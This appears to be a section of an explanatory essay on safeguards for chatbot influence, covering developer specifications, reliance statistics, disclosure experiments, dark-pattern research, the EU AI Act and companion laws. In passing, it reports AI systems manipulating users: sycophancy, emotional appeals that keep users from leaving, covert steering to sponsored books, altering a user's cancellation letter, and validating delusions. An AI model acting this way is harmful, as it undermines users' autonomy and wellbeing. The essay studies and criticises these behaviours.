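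When someone has a decision to make, such as whether to resign from a job, the AI should say what it doesn't know and leave them enough of the reasoning to form and defend their own view. It can argue openly for an option, but it should present the alternatives fairly and check whether the conversation has changed the person's priorities. If they have thought about it and still want to resign, it should write the resignation letter they asked for.

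## Safeguards in products and law, and whether they work

A safeguard can change a chatbot's replies without affecting the people who read them. Developers and lawmakers mostly check the replies, for example whether the chatbot says it is an AI. Far fewer studies have checked whether safeguards help people decide more freely.

### What developers require of their models

OpenAI sets out the behaviour it wants from its models in a public document, the Model Spec. In October 2026 it reorganized the document around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The model should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and open, support human agency, and show care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes facilitating human agency as strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose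 and act for themselves".

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the new text's guidance on friction and paternalism for a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise the likely consequences and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its guess about what they will eventually want as a decision they have already made. If the person thinking of quitting asked for a resignation letter, the model could mention their two months of savings, but it should write the letter if they still wanted it.

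日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report on the revised Model Spec, describes a harder case. A user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a chocolate cake. Under the rules, the model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait a little. Simply ordering the cake would ignore the earlier request, and flatly refusing would give that request too much weight, so both break the rules. Asking seems right, although the startup experiment suggests that even a polite question can affect what people do.

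The cake example is also easier than most real cases because the user had explicitly asked for help with self-control. Someone who spent a week deciding to stay in their job, by contrast, never asked a chatbot to hold them to that decision. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases.

Under other rules, if a request conflicts with a skill the user wants to learn, the model should briefly explain the trade-off and let them choose between handing over the task and working on it together. It should encourage contact with other people where this fits the user's goals, and 日本時事新聞 adds that the model shouldn't turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture. Users can ask it to argue for one side, but it shouldn't assume they want this based only on what it thinks they would like to hear.

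Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on explaining reasons. It says people should return to Claude as they would to a friend who is good for them, not out of compulsion. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, so Claude can write code for someone who doesn't want to learn programming. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. The constitution also says Claude should encourage independent thinking, partly because a model that talks to so many people could push them towards the same views. If Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it should treat that as a sign of manipulation.

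Both documents describe aims. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the Model Spec usually describes behaviour the company hopes to reach within about three months, and that training can accidentally produce different behaviour. It also repeats a commitment to optimize replies for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. Users can't verify this from a conversation, because a reply that keeps someone talking may look the same whether or not it helps them.

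### What the published figures on emotional reliance count

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 1.2 million people a week. The company looked for signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

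OpenAI also reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97% of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, up from 50% for the previous version. OpenAI chose both the conversations and the standard for a good reply, and the test measured the model's replies rather than whether anyone became less reliant.

For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Anthropic researchers and their colleagues used software to classify about 1.5 million Claude conversations. They found severe attachment in roughly 1 in 1,200 and severe reliance or dependency in roughly 1 in 2,500. OpenAI's main figure is a share of people in a week and Anthropic's is a share of conversations, so they can't show which product creates more attachment. Both also depend on what users write. A classifier that looks for affection could miss a very reliant user who asks a chatbot about every decision in a businesslike tone.

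### Telling people they are talking to an AI

Disclosure is the most common legal requirement, but the evidence that it changes behaviour is some of the weakest. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. Some were told that an AI wrote it, some that a human expert did, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by about 10 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone believed the labels, but the labels did not significantly change how far opinions moved.

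The earlier experiments on sycophancy gave a similar result, and labeling books as sponsored did little to stop a chatbot from selling them. A label that identifies the source of an argument doesn't show users what the argument leaves out.

Companion users are even less likely to learn anything new from reminders, since people can grieve for a companion they know is software. A reminder might still correct the belief that a chatbot is conscious. Relationship-seeking replies strengthened that belief in the four-week trial, but the trial didn't test reminders. People are entitled to know what they are talking to, but they shouldn't expect the knowledge to protect them.

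### Limits on simulated feeling and appeals to stay

*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the US nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, identifies 37 manipulative or deceptive design patterns that could appear in chatbots and groups them into five areas.

| Area | Examples |
|---|---|
| Data and memory exploitation | Sharing data by default, obstacles to deleting an account |
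| Informationally misleading design | Claiming to be a therapist, sycophancy |
| User autonomy compromised for engagement | Prolonging conversations, unpredictable behaviour |
| False social and emotional connection | Simulated vulnerability, emotional language |
| Incentivized and coercive monetization | Pressured selling, hidden advertising |

Joshi and colleagues built the list by filtering hundreds of existing classifications of dark patterns, then looked for examples in chatbots. The list therefore shows designers what to look for, but not how common or harmful each pattern is. It includes patterns that nobody intended, since a model can produce them without being instructed to. The researchers accept that some users welcome emotional features. They recommend making simulated emotion and roleplay opt-in, and avoiding artificially prolonged conversations.

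Experiments that varied these behaviours directly provide good evidence for limiting them. People were less sad to part from AI that avoided forming a relationship with them, with no detectable loss of helpfulness or emotional health. People also left conversations with AI companions sooner when the reply to their goodbye wasn't manipulative.

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec includes such limits, and no user or developer can override them (OpenAI, 2025). If a user says they feel lonely, the model may offer to talk, but it may not say that talking to them makes it happy or that they are special to it. If a user asks whether to leave a partner, the model should help them work out what has changed instead of answering yes.

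OpenAI has also changed how its models talk to users. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in March 2026 reduced teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which resemble the hints that companion apps use to delay users who say goodbye. Another update, in October, reduced flattering language for free users and subscribers to the cheapest plan. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* records that it left the main model for Plus and Pro subscribers unchanged. Neither announcement includes data on what users did afterwards.

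Making an AI's wording less emotional can't prevent every harm. Xu and colleagues argue that a less emotional reply, such as "That sounds difficult; here are some options", can do the same harm as "I understand, and I am here" if both are available without limit. The trial partly supports them, since the conversation's topic affected reliance more than the AI's manner did.

### Making people think before they see the answer

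Cognitive forcing functions interrupt quick decisions so that people think for themselves. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such functions with 199 people who had to replace an ingredient in a meal to cut its carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements, some of them wrong. Some participants had to choose before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they clicked a button.

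People accepted wrong suggestions less often with the forcing designs than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away, but they still accepted some. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the help least.

A related approach works with chatbots in education. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practise mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a version that gave teacher-designed hints, or no AI. Students did better in practice with either chatbot. In a later exam without AI, those who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while the hints largely prevented this loss.

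Neither experiment involved a persuader. Some of the persuasion experiments included a form of cognitive forcing, because participants had to commit to an answer before the AI spoke. In the stock-ranking experiment, most people who heard personal arguments still changed their ranking, so writing down a first ranking did not reliably protect them. It may have helped somewhat, but the experiment had no comparison group that skipped this step.

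For the person thinking of quitting, a written first answer is probably most useful as a record to compare with what they think after the conversation. If they have changed their mind, they can ask why. They may be happy with the change if a fact about notice periods persuaded them, but may prefer to wait if it was an hour of sympathy.

### Control over memory and personalization

The 2026 Model Spec tells the model to carry forward a user's corrections and to distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. It also forbids unsupported claims about what the system has stored or deleted. Joshi and colleagues want products to be private by default and to let people review, restrict, export and delete their data.

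These controls would help with outdated notes, such as "wants to leave their job" after the person has decided to stay. They would probably do less about attachment, because memory had no detectable effect on most measures of the relationship in the four-week trial. Deleting old notes also wouldn't stop a chatbot from using what someone has just told it. People in the stock experiment were influenced even though they noticed the personal details.

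Nobody appears to have tested whether people make different decisions when they can inspect a chatbot's memory. The experiment on X's feed suggests that turning off a ranking may not undo its effects, since people kept following the accounts it had introduced. Similarly, someone who deletes a chatbot's notes about their terrible manager keeps the opinion they formed of the manager while discussing those notes.

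### Breaks and referral to people

The best large-scale evidence on break reminders comes from gambling. Auer and Griffiths (2015) analysed 1.6 million online slot-machine sessions in which a message appeared after 1,000 consecutive games. A simple message led 0.67% of players to stop, while a version that also compared their play with other people's and addressed common mistaken beliefs led 1.39% to. Almost everyone kept playing after either message. Chatbot users may respond differently, particularly those who don't use chatbots compulsively.

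A reminder to take a break can also come at a bad moment. Someone who has just described suicidal thoughts might feel rejected by it. Xu and colleagues use the term "pathogenic vulnerability" for harm that a protective measure creates or worsens. OpenAI's 2025 rules barred the model from changing the subject or quitting a conversation about mental health, and required it to gently encourage the user to seek more support and to provide crisis resources where appropriate.

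Referring users to other people probably affects some of them, given how many said they had followed a chatbot's advice about their personal lives. But researchers have mostly measured whether chatbots make these referrals, not whether users act on them. A recommendation to see a therapist may have no effect on someone who turned to a chatbot because they couldn't afford therapy.

### The European ban on manipulation

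The EU's AI Act has prohibited certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. Article 5 applies if a system meets all of these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People therefore take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
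4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, and it too applies only when the harm is significant. According to the Act's introductory text, the company need not have intended the harm, and the harm can accumulate over time. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Since August 2026, the Act has also required providers to ensure that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious.

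The ban's harm condition excludes much of what the experiments found. The table gives a plausible reading of how the ban would apply to a commercial product that did the same things. No court has ruled on these cases.

| Finding | Did it alter a decision? | Significant harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot covertly steers readers to sponsored books | Yes, for many people | Very unlikely for a book costing about $7 |
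| Companion appeals to users not to leave | Yes, they stayed longer | Unlikely for one conversation, possible if it happens every night |
| Relationship-seeking AI increases sadness at parting | It changed feelings and intentions | Unlikely at the average size measured |
| Sycophantic AI makes people less willing to apologize | It changed what people intended to do | Usually hard to show |
| Assistant replaces a cancellation letter with a suspension | Yes, for most people | Possible if a large sum depends on the letter |
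| Chatbot validates a delusion | Possibly | Yes in severe cases, but the cause may be disputed |

Akbulut and colleagues' distinction between outcome harm and process harm explains the gap. The ban covers manipulation that leads to serious outcome harm, whereas many of these cases involve process harm. This limit is arguably reasonable, since a law that punished every misleading compliment would be unworkable. But small losses to several million customers can add up to a large one, even if no individual customer suffers significant harm.

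A practice that falls below this threshold can still be illegal. EU consumer law already prohibits hidden advertising that affects a purchase, even without significant harm, so it would probably cover the covert bookseller. The law is much harder to apply to the companion's effect on a friendship. Joshi and colleagues describe the same difficulty in US law, which focuses on practices that get people to give up money, data or something else of value and can miss psychological harm that builds up gradually.

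### Companion laws in the United States and China

In the United States, individual states passed the first laws on AI companions. New York's has applied since November 2025. It requires companion services to tell users that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. It also requires the services to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring people to crisis services.

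California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. Companies must disclose that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and must publish a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship. It excludes those used only for customer service, so it wouldn't apply to most shopping assistants.

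An early version of the California bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent their chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. Legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. Evidence on unpredictable rewards from chatbots was limited then and still is, but of all the bill's provisions, this one came closest to addressing the tactics that companion apps use when people say goodbye.

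China has gone further, with interim measures on human-like AI services that took effect in July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 barred providers from designing services to cause addiction, control users psychologically or replace social contact, and from obstructing users who want to leave. It also called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use and for a human to take over when a user explicitly mentions suicide. Providers would have to assess users' emotions to spot dependence, which carries the privacy risks already described.

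Rules for minors depend on knowing who is a minor. Xu and colleagues point out that age checks are imperfect and that users learn which disclosures trigger restrictions.

The time limits are also poorly matched to the evidence. In the four-week trial, sadness at parting rose even though people talked to the AI for at most about ten minutes a day, so they would probably never have seen a reminder set for two or three hours. A ban on obstructing people who want to leave would apply from the first conversation.
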